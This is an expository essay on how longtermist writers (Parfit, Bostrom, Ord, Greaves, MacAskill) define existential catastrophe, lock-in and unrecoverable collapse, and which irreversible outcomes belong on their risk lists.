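# Extinction and Trajectory Change as Irreversible Outcomes in Longtermist Risk Lists

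## Background: what the lists are for and the terms they use

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today. Writers who hold this view make lists of grave risks limited to outcomes that nobody could later reverse, but they disagree about which outcomes qualify. Human extinction appears on every list. Some writers add a collapse of civilization without recovery, or a badly flawed future that lasts for millions of years. Others add any lasting change in how good the future is, even a modest one.

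A list of the irreversible choices of the coming decades can include only those that could end humanity, or all those that could permanently make its future worse. The narrower list covers how states handle their nuclear weapons, who can obtain the means to engineer a lethal virus, and whether anyone builds a superintelligent machine whose goals lead it to kill people. The broader list includes all of these and adds whether to found a permanent world government, what legal rights to give digital beings (minds that run on computers), and how to divide up the resources of space. None of these three added choices need cause any deaths, but MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, name them all among the matters that people could settle permanently once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

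A list of extinction risks and a list of trajectory changes can both include building AGI, but for different reasons. Someone listing extinction risks would remove it if convinced that the AGI would kill no one, while someone listing trajectory changes would still want to know who controls it and whose values it will act on.

People make such lists to decide where scarce effort should go. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives this purpose for its own list, which ranks the ways humanity might die out by how probable Bostrom thought each was. It separates disasters from which humanity could recover from those that would be irreversible. Even a very large harm does not belong on the list if people will get another chance to deal with its consequences. A world war fought with conventional weapons, for example, would be horrible but recoverable. A list can be too short and omit a decision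 that nobody will be able to revisit, or too long and spread attention over problems that later generations could have handled.

### Longtermism and expected value

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, distinguish longtermism from strong longtermism. Longtermism holds that we should be particularly concerned with making the long-term future go well. Strong longtermism holds that, in many of the situations we face, nothing about our present actions matters more than their effect on the long-term future. They accept a hundred years from now as the start of the "long term".

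Their argument's two premises are that an enormous number of people may live after us and that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. To support the second, they imagine a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people from it in a hundred years, where the choice affects nothing else. They think it is clear that you should spare the two.

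Nobody knows how many people will live, so longtermists reason with expected values. The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10<sup>17</sup> people would live in that case. Multiplying by 0.1% gives an expected 100 trillion people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

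With a total of that size, even a very small change in the odds of survival matters a great deal. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That reduction is worth 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 per life.

The 0.1% is an assumption, which they defend by saying that it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% confident in an earlier end. The sum also counts a life that never begins as a loss. They concede that some people care about making lives go well but see no value in adding more good lives, and that for such people extinction may not be so bad. They reply that extinction is only one of the lasting conditions whose likelihood we can affect, and mention the values of powerful AI systems and the damage from a warmer climate as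 others. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) likewise treats extinction and other persistent states as separate routes by which people today could affect the far future. Someone can therefore accept longtermism, even strong longtermism, without having decided which outcomes belong on the list.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the later discussion goes back to two pages by the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the very end of a long book on ethics and personal identity, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to set three outcomes side by side:

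1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war kills 99% of the people alive at the time.
3. Nuclear war kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, but he believed most people would think the opposite. Counting only deaths supports their view, since in a world of eight billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more.

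His reason was how much time remains. The Earth will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of civilization's possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the war that kills 99% of people may continue that history, but the war that kills everyone ends it, so the world loses nearly all of its possible history as well as the last 1% of its people.

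He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the vast reduction in possible happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They would see extinction as terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds would have come in future centuries.

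In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) quotes the passage and estimates how many future human lives Earth could support. If at least one billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. Bostrom regards this as the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

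Not everyone accepts the starting point. Some moral principles imply that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one, and a world without future people contains no one for whom it is worse. Parfit (2017) returned to such principles more than thirty years later and judged them deeply mistaken, though not obviously so.

Neither group's reason depends on the last person dying, although Parfit's comparison is usually remembered as an argument about extinction. Its two bad outcomes are wars that differ only in whether anyone survives. But if the survivors of the lesser war never rebuilt, or built a wretched society that lasted for the rest of the billion years, most of the happiness that utilitarians value would still be lost, and so would most of the achievements that lovers of the arts and sciences value. Parfit did not pursue this thought in those two pages, but later writers did,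 and the dispute over the lists grew out of it.

### Trajectory and lock-in

Comparing futures that all have people in them requires a way to describe the course each future takes. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, uses the word "trajectory" for this. A trajectory is a rough summary of how the world unfolds over time in the respects that matter on a large scale, such as how rich and happy people are, what technologies they have, how far their science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall. Beckstead suggests picturing a set of graphs, each showing one of these quantities over time. Extinction ends every line. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might raise a few of the lines a little and, if the effect persisted, keep them raised. Beckstead calls very persistent shifts of either kind trajectory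 changes.

He also noticed that large and small shifts can both be measured by how much they change the expected value of the future. An x% risk of extinction lowers that value by x%. If a good future is worth 100 and an empty one is worth zero, a 10% risk of extinction gives an expected value of 90, and cutting the risk to 9% raises it to 91. Leaving the risk at 10% and making the future that follows survival about 1.1% better has nearly the same effect, since nine-tenths of 101.1 is about 91. This calculation doesn't show which of the two changes is easier to bring about.

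The sum assumes that the improvement lasts. A gain in moral values that fades within three generations does almost nothing for a million-year future. This is why lock-in matters. MacAskill and Assadi use the term to mean that civilization enters a state, or the pull of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare this to a golf ball blown about a putting green by the wind. The ball keeps changing position while it is on the turf, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Human extinction is such a hole, since the chance that humanity would evolve again is tiny. The "pull" of a state corresponds to the slope around the hole, where the ball is still moving but its final position is predictable.

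In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on predictability. They count a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. The term "lock-in" is slightly misleading because change may still be possible. MacAskill points out that the rulers of a society might be able to change it but never choose to. A locked-in feature can also keep changing. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change a good deal over the following centuries, but that country's victory over its rival could still shape everything that followed. MacAskill accepts that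 this definition leaves no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence.

People could lock in good institutions as well as bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want to improve the lock-ins that do occur, as well as avoid harmful ones.

A sceptic would object that history offers very few examples of permanent change. Empires and creeds change or disappear, and the effects of what we do now will probably fade in the same way, with extinction as the one exception. MacAskill's essay responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but eventually settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that a long period of change can end in a permanent state. Whether anything short of extinction would become permanent depends on particular mechanisms, such as AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely, and on how likely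 those are.

### From extinction to lock-in

The categories on the lists have accumulated over about four decades. In 1984 Parfit explained why the death of everyone would be so much worse than the death of almost everyone. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as the risk of extinction or of anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he argued that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In 2013 he revised the classification, noted that most discussion so far had dealt with extinction alone, and restated a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the same year Beckstead argued that the general trajectory of our descendants over millions of years or more matters most,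 and he included smaller lasting changes to it.

Two books then took these ideas to a wider public. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers existential risk and gives the highest priority to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism and places improving society's values alongside the survival of civilization. MacAskill's essay series for Forethought, *Better Futures* (2025), moved the emphasis from avoiding near-term catastrophe to improving the futures in which we survive. One essay in the series, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, gives his guess that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or a loss of control to AI. In 2026, MacAskill and Assadi rejected maxipok and proposed that altruists attend to "grand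 challenges", events in which people's decisions shift the expected value of Earth-originating life by 0.1% or more.

MacAskill and Assadi present their proposal as the next step in a progression from the fear of nuclear winter to extinction in general, then to existential risk, and now to lock-in. The actual order was less tidy, since Beckstead was already using the widest of these categories in 2013 and Ord's book used a narrower one seven years later. Even if earlier writers were right to widen the list, that does not show that the next widening is right.

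It is still disputed whether outcomes short of extinction belong on a list of irreversible risks and, if they do, which decisions about advanced AI, left off under an extinction-only test, must be added.

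## Existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord define it

Longtermist writers use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other outcome that is about as bad and as permanent. Bostrom's classifications of 2002 and 2013 and Ord's in *The Precipice* all include extinction, but they sort the remaining cases differently. They also leave it somewhat unclear whether a disaster counts if humanity has a small chance of recovering from it.

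### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Examples of the other five categories are a stolen car (personal and endurable), a fatal car crash (personal and terminal), a recession in one country (local and endurable), genocide (local and terminal) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global and endurable).

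Bostrom called a harm "terminal" if it killed its victims or permanently took away most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, as a lifetime prison sentence or permanent enslavement would. Because he treated humanity as a possible victim of such harm, he could count a disaster that leaves people alive as existential.

He then sorted existential risks into four types:

- A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct.
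- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

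An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a bang. A crunch could occur if civilization collapsed and the survivors could not rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. In one of Bostrom's examples of a shriek, a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself vastly more intelligent and then prevents anyone else from doing the same. A whimper might result from a race to colonize space won by those who spend all their resources on sending out more colonists.

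A world government could cause a crunch if a religious or ecological movement came to rule the world and used surveillance to stop technological progress for good. An intolerant government that presided over a posthuman world would cause a shriek if it chose to realize only a very small part of the good things that world could contain. The two regimes might feel much the same to their subjects, since they differ in how far technology has advanced.

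Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. He gave shrieks a substantial probability but found them harder to identify, because doing so requires first saying what is desirable. For example, many people want very much not to die. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would miss it. He left that problem unresolved.

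### The 2013 definition and its four classes

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also enlarged the grid, which now classifies the scope of a risk as personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting many generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). It classifies severity as imperceptible, endurable or crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life). Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

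The larger grid makes it easier to place Parfit's two wars. A war that kills 99% of people is crushing for its victims, but the survivors rebuild, so only the war that kills everyone is crushing for all later generations.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) describes an earlier version of the grid as a graphic representation of Bostrom's verbal definition. However, the 2013 grid and definition do not always match. Suppose technology permanently stops advancing at a level slightly above today's and people go on living comfortably. Humanity has lost most of its potential, so the case fits the definition. But nobody's quality of life has fallen, unless we compare people's lives with those they might have had. Bostrom needs that comparison because he holds that all the outcomes on his list involve "pan-generational crushing".

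His four classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes and build superintelligent minds. It need not actually do these things, as long as it could do them easily and quickly if it chose. The classes are:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
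- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and cannot be put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into unrecovered collapse, in which humanity permanently loses much of its present capability; plateauing, in which progress levels off far below maturity; and recurrent collapse, in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. He divides flawed realization into unconsummated realization, in which humanity never puts its mature technology to good use, and ephemeral realization, in which it does so at first but is bound to decline because of how it reached maturity.

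Extinction and stagnation can overlap, because a civilization that stagnates on Earth will eventually die out without reaching maturity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage happened when the regime took hold, because extinction was then only a matter of time. Someone listing risks in order to prevent irreversible losses would therefore want to include the takeover.

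Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. We can find out whether a civilization has reached technological maturity without deciding what is good, but we need some view of what is valuable to say that it has realized only a small part of the possible value. For example, he suggests that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilization that never helped them could count as a flawed realization. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the whole field to the values of one group. Bostrom accepts that some cases will be contested, but he expects general agreement that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers it never used, would be a dismal failure.

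Bostrom also changed how he treated extinction. In 2002 he implicitly assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing, and said that if this were false, the end of humanity should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would regard as relatively benign. This makes extinction easier to classify, but it also means that an existential catastrophe might not be bad.

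### Subsequent ruination

Bostrom included subsequent ruination for completeness but said that readers need not worry about it in practice. He argued that people today can affect what happens after technological maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches it in good condition, which means avoiding the other three classes. He had treated one case the same way in 2002, when he listed conquest by a hostile alien civilization as a whimper and left the problem to future generations.

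The class is still useful in calculations. Suppose that four in five good starts at technological maturity lead to a future worth 100, and the fifth ends in ruin and is worth nothing. Getting humanity safely to that point is then worth 80 on average, rather than 100. Estimating how much we gain by reducing the other risks therefore requires estimating this one too.

Bostrom thought a mature civilization might have an extremely low probability of ruin if its initial arrangements were right. Self-sustaining colonies in space would protect it from a disaster on any one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and it would have superintelligent advice. The main danger might come from extraterrestrials or, if we live in a simulation, from whoever is running it. Bostrom does not count the heat death of the universe as ruin. If a civilization has realized a reasonably large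 part of its potential before physical limits end it, he calls the result an "existential success".

Decline after maturity can also belong to ephemeral realization, if the way humanity reached maturity had already made the decline inevitable. Present choices may well affect declines of that kind. But a start can fall short of the best available without dooming a civilization. Suppose that one set of choices today would leave a mature civilization with a 30% chance of later ruin and another would leave it with a 10% chance. Neither start is dismally flawed, so we cannot choose between them by trying to avoid the other three classes. Yet a fifth of the value of the future depends on the choice. In a case like this, avoiding the other classes is not the same as securing "the best possible prospects for subsequent development", though Bostrom writes as if it were.

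### What "humanity" and "extinction" mean

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, *Homo sapiens* would end, but humanity in his sense would continue. He adds that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

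Bostrom's category of human extinction is therefore narrower than the ordinary meaning. It excludes the death of the last *Homo sapiens* if intelligent successors carry on, or if humanity had already reached technological maturity. Bostrom thinks it is very far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve on Earth to take our place, and that this would be even less likely if the disaster that killed us also killed the great apes. Such a species might also lack the qualities we value.

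Bostrom also considers a harder case, in which machines that lack consciousness replace biological minds. The resulting civilization might be wealthy and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. He classes this future as an unconsummated realization, since intelligent life from Earth survives and reaches maturity.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reaches a definition of extinction that would include the replacement of humanity by unconscious machines. She starts from the extinction of the human species and revises the definition in steps. The extinction has to be premature, because our species will end some day whatever we do. It cannot concern our species alone, because successors with the properties that make humans morally special would be an adequate replacement. It also cannot concern only life on Earth, because our descendants might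 have moved elsewhere. She ends with the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which unconscious machines would not continue because they are not sentient. She notes, however, that a takeover by such machines need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The same difficulty arises with a superintelligence that kills everyone. Bostrom listed it in 2002 as a bang, although the machine itself would be intelligent and come from Earth.

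### Ord's definition and how it matches Bostrom's

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, that would be superfluous, since humanity loses its potential if it goes extinct. He also uses "humanity" broadly. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an online essay on his definitions, includes his remark that the word is not supposed to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

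*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a companion essay, quotes a passage in which Ord counts nearly complete destruction as well as total destruction, including cases that leave a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the thresholds vague.

Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, but permanently in a form with little value. Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of world that results, while Bostrom also considers whether the loss comes before or after technological maturity. The table matches the two schemes and adds the nearest of Bostrom's 2002 types.

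| Bostrom, 2013 | Bostrom, 2002 | Ord | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Extinction | Closely, except that Ord does not require extinction to come before technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation: unrecovered collapse | Crunch | Unrecoverable collapse | Closely |
| Permanent stagnation: plateauing | Crunch | No separate category; dystopia by elimination | Poorly, since life on the plateau may be pleasant |
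| Permanent stagnation: recurrent collapse | Crunch | No separate category; collapse is the nearest | Partly, since civilization does recover, but never for good |
| Flawed realization: unconsummated | Shriek | Unrecoverable dystopia | Closely, except where no conscious beings remain |
| Flawed realization: ephemeral | Whimper | Any of the three | Depends on how the decline ends |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Any of the three | Depends on the form the ruin takes |

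Plateauing fits Ord's three types least well. People on a permanent plateau are not extinct, and their civilization has not collapsed. If the three types cover every case, their world must be a dystopia, even if they live as well as people in rich countries do today. The word fits only if we compare their world with what humanity could have achieved. A reader who takes "dystopia" in its usual sense would probably leave a comfortable plateau off a list of existential catastrophes, although it meets Ord's general definition.

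Ord also has no separate category for subsequent ruination, but this causes less trouble because each case clearly fits one of his three types. If hostile aliens wiped out a mature civilization, that would be an extinction, and if they enslaved it, that would be a dystopia. Ord's types do not separate these distant cases from the ones that people can affect now.

### The best reachable future or the expected future

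Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by a loss of "potential", which leaves open how to measure potential. Greaves examines two measures that Ord considers in a note to *The Precipice*: the value of the best future still open to humanity, and the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had earlier defined an existential catastrophe without reference to potential, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

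A numerical example shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the best future humanity can reach is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero. Much could go wrong, so the expected value of the future is 50. A totalitarian regime then takes over the world. Life under it is worth nothing, but there is a 1-in-20 chance that it will fall and humanity will regain its earlier prospects. The best reachable future is still worth 100, but the expected value is now 1/20 × 50, or 2.5.

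If potential is the value of the best reachable future, humanity has lost none of it, and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. But if potential is expected value, humanity has lost 95% of it, and the takeover clearly is one. Bostrom's 2013 definition gives no clear answer, because the loss is drastic but may not be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord found the same when they considered a similar regime. It seems wrong to exclude the takeover, because we should want to prevent it for the same reasons we want to prevent other existential catastrophes.

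Ord's best-policy suggestion depends on whose policy we mean. If "humanity" includes the dictators, the best policy is for them to step down, so humanity's potential is about what it was before they took power. Greaves rejects the suggestion for this reason. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because we do not expect everyone to follow the best policy. If only the subjects' choices count, their poor chance of success lowers the estimate of humanity's potential.

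If the regime does fall, expected value rises from 2.5 to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before an existential eucatastrophe. They borrow the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. On their definitions, humanity has then had an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves also considers a definition based on the value humanity actually loses, rather than the expected loss. On that definition, we would have to wait to find out whether the takeover was a catastrophe.

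| Basis of the definition | Is the takeover an existential catastrophe? | What if the regime later falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Still no |
| Permanent and drastic loss of potential (Bostrom) | Unclear | The loss was not permanent, so it was not a catastrophe |
| Destruction of potential, with a remote chance of recovery allowed (Ord) | Yes, if 1 in 20 is remote enough | It was a catastrophe from which humanity unexpectedly recovered |
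| Value of the best reachable future | No | Still no |
| Expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Yes | It was a catastrophe, and a eucatastrophe followed |
| Value actually lost | Probably | No, if humanity then flourishes |

Greaves objects more generally to measuring potential by the best reachable future, because hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Counting only realistic futures would require deciding how probable a future must be to count as realistic, which already involves weighing probabilities. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

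Her conclusion is persuasive for the regime in the example, but a different example supports the other side. Suppose humanity has a 1-in-20 chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise achieve nothing, for an expected value of 5. A world government then guarantees a modest future worth 5 and permanently rules out anything better. Expected value has not changed, so on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition no catastrophe has occurred. But the best reachable future has fallen from 100 to 5, which looks like a permanent and drastic destruction of potential. On the expected-value definition, then, the more optimistic we were about the future beforehand, the more reason we have to list the founding of such a government.

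Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, humanity can also suffer several existential catastrophes in a row. If the regime's subjects later lose their last hope of escape, that counts as another one. In the example, the takeover reduces expected value by 47.5, and this later loss reduces it by 2.5. Both are large fractions of the expected value humanity had at the time, so the number of catastrophes does not show how much humanity has lost.

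### Greaves's definition and the choice of probabilities

Greaves prefers to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures the fraction against what we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Let *V* be the expected value of the future before an event, *V*<sub>C</sub> its expected value given the event, and *V*<sub>X</sub> its expected value given painless extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and

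*V* − *V*<sub>C</sub> > α(*V* − *V*<sub>X</sub>)

where α is the fraction that we decide to call large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover costs 50 − 2.5, or 47.5, and extinction would cost 50. The ratio is 0.95, so the takeover qualifies on either threshold. The same formula can handle outcomes worse than extinction. If life under the regime were worth −20 instead of zero, expected value would fall to −16.5. The loss would be 66.5, a third more than the loss from extinction.

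This standard works only if premature extinction is very bad, and Greaves acknowledges that some views in population ethics deny this. People who hold such views may still regard a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe, but they would need to compare it with something other than extinction.

Greaves includes the word "permanent" because of an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as great as from extinction. She thinks it may be useful to exclude this case because the dangers that worry people in practice would lower the value of the whole future. A list of irreversible outcomes needs some condition of this sort.

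But the condition also raises the problem of the regime that falls again. If the loss has to turn out to be permanent, the takeover was never a catastrophe. It was one if it only had to lower the expected value of the future from every later date onwards, judged by the evidence available when it happened. Greaves is willing to call the regime's fall a eucatastrophe that follows a catastrophe, which is consistent with the second reading.

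Any definition based on expected value also needs a source of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, but Greaves finds it hard to say which ones. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and no event changes that. We could instead use the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of human affairs, as when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many levels of description to choose from. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those the available evidence supports.

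Evidential probabilities create their own problem, because discovering a past catastrophe can look like a new one. Suppose a dictatorship has already taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that it can never fall. The evidence available to everyone else supports a 20% chance that it will last forever, which would be worth nothing, and an 80% chance that it will fall, which would restore prospects worth 50. The expected value is 40. Then people find documents showing that the regime is permanent. If we simply update on the discovery, expected value drops from 40 to almost zero, so the discovery appears to be an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened.

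To avoid this result, Greaves considers what the discovery would cause. Finding the documents does not make the regime permanent, so we should keep the 80% chance that it will fall and suppose that in those cases the documents are misleading. The expected value stays at 40, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. This procedure, called counterfactual imaging, comes from a theory of rational choice that judges actions by what they cause and ignores what they are evidence for. A list drawn up this way would include the takeover but not the discovery.

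### Existential risk and extinction risk in practice

Scholars of human extinction often also discuss existential risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) introduces it as a closely related term and gives Bostrom's broad definition. Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that many of the broader cases are not obviously about the existence of anything. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because people outside the field will understand it.

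The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe matters when people quote probabilities. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the issue typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%. In a note he cited an informal poll of experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. He also cited the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century. The poll and Stern Review figures cover only extinction, so they leave out futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or realizes only a small part of its potential.

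## Unrecoverable collapse and permanent stagnation

Most writers who have studied the question think humanity would probably rebuild after a global collapse. They base this on a short historical record and some rough arithmetic. If they are right, leaving permanent collapse out of an estimate of existential risk would not change the estimate much.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of permanent stagnation: unrecovered collapse, plateauing and recurrent collapse. Each has a temporary counterpart that does not count as an existential catastrophe. If people regain today's capabilities 5,000 years after a collapse, the collapse was a setback. A few centuries without growth would be a pause rather than a plateau. If civilization collapses and recovers several times before one recovery lasts and leads to maturity, the earlier collapses were also setbacks.

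People living a thousand years after a collapse might be unable to tell whether civilization would ever recover, because that depends on what happens later. Anyone who lists unrecoverable collapse as a risk is therefore making a prediction about the survivors' descendants.

### Why Bostrom counts stagnation as a great loss

Bostrom defines stagnation descriptively, by level of technology, so he separately explains why falling short of technological maturity would be a catastrophe. Mature technology would let humanity turn matter and energy into valuable lives far more efficiently, and gather far more of both by settling space.

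He estimates that Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and that the accessible universe could support at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life, or 10<sup>32</sup> lives of a hundred years each. By these estimates, a comfortable civilization that stayed on Earth would have one life for every 10<sup>16</sup> it could have had.

That ratio will not matter to someone who sees no value in adding more good lives. For readers who are not utilitarians, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes justice, knowledge and the arts. An unrecovered collapse would badly damage that project, but a plateau might not, since people could still improve their laws and write music with the technology they had. The case for listing a comfortable plateau therefore depends more on the value of very large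 numbers of lives than the case for listing a collapse does.

### Why recovery might fail

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but from which they could never rebuild. He called a breakdown of civilization that leaves survivors "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In 2013 he wrote that a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why recovery would not occur. He suggested the loss of a critical resource, an irreversible decline in the human gene pool, or a destructive discovery that nobody could erase as possible causes. Ord described another possible cause to the Los Angeles Review of Books, a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as civilization.

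The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has examined whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She thinks extinction is unlikely after a catastrophe that kills 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people, though she is least confident about the last. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls below somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

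One of Rodriguez's reasons is that the survivors would live in many separate places. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. She acknowledges that the true figure would be higher if the same dangers struck many groups at once. A winter that ruined harvests on every continent would be one such danger.

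She also gives some reassurance about the gene pool. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

A small population can survive and still forget important skills. Rodriguez discusses this in a rough draft on stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020 and posted more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group may have nobody who surpasses the teachers. The people of one archipelago in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations. European builders mostly lost the art of making concrete until 1824, even though the concrete Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

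Rodriguez thinks books would be decisive in rebuilding civilization after a collapse. She counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry climates could last for centuries, but some of her estimates of recovery time are tens of thousands of years. The libraries would help only if people used them early and kept copying what they learned.

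People have already extracted the most accessible coal and oil. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilization, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a second industrial revolution would therefore have to take a different path. According to a summary by A Happier World, which makes videos about longtermism, MacAskill's chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. That would leave 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. But without easily accessible coal, they would find it extremely hard to industrialize. On this view, closing coal plants now would also preserve a means of recovery.

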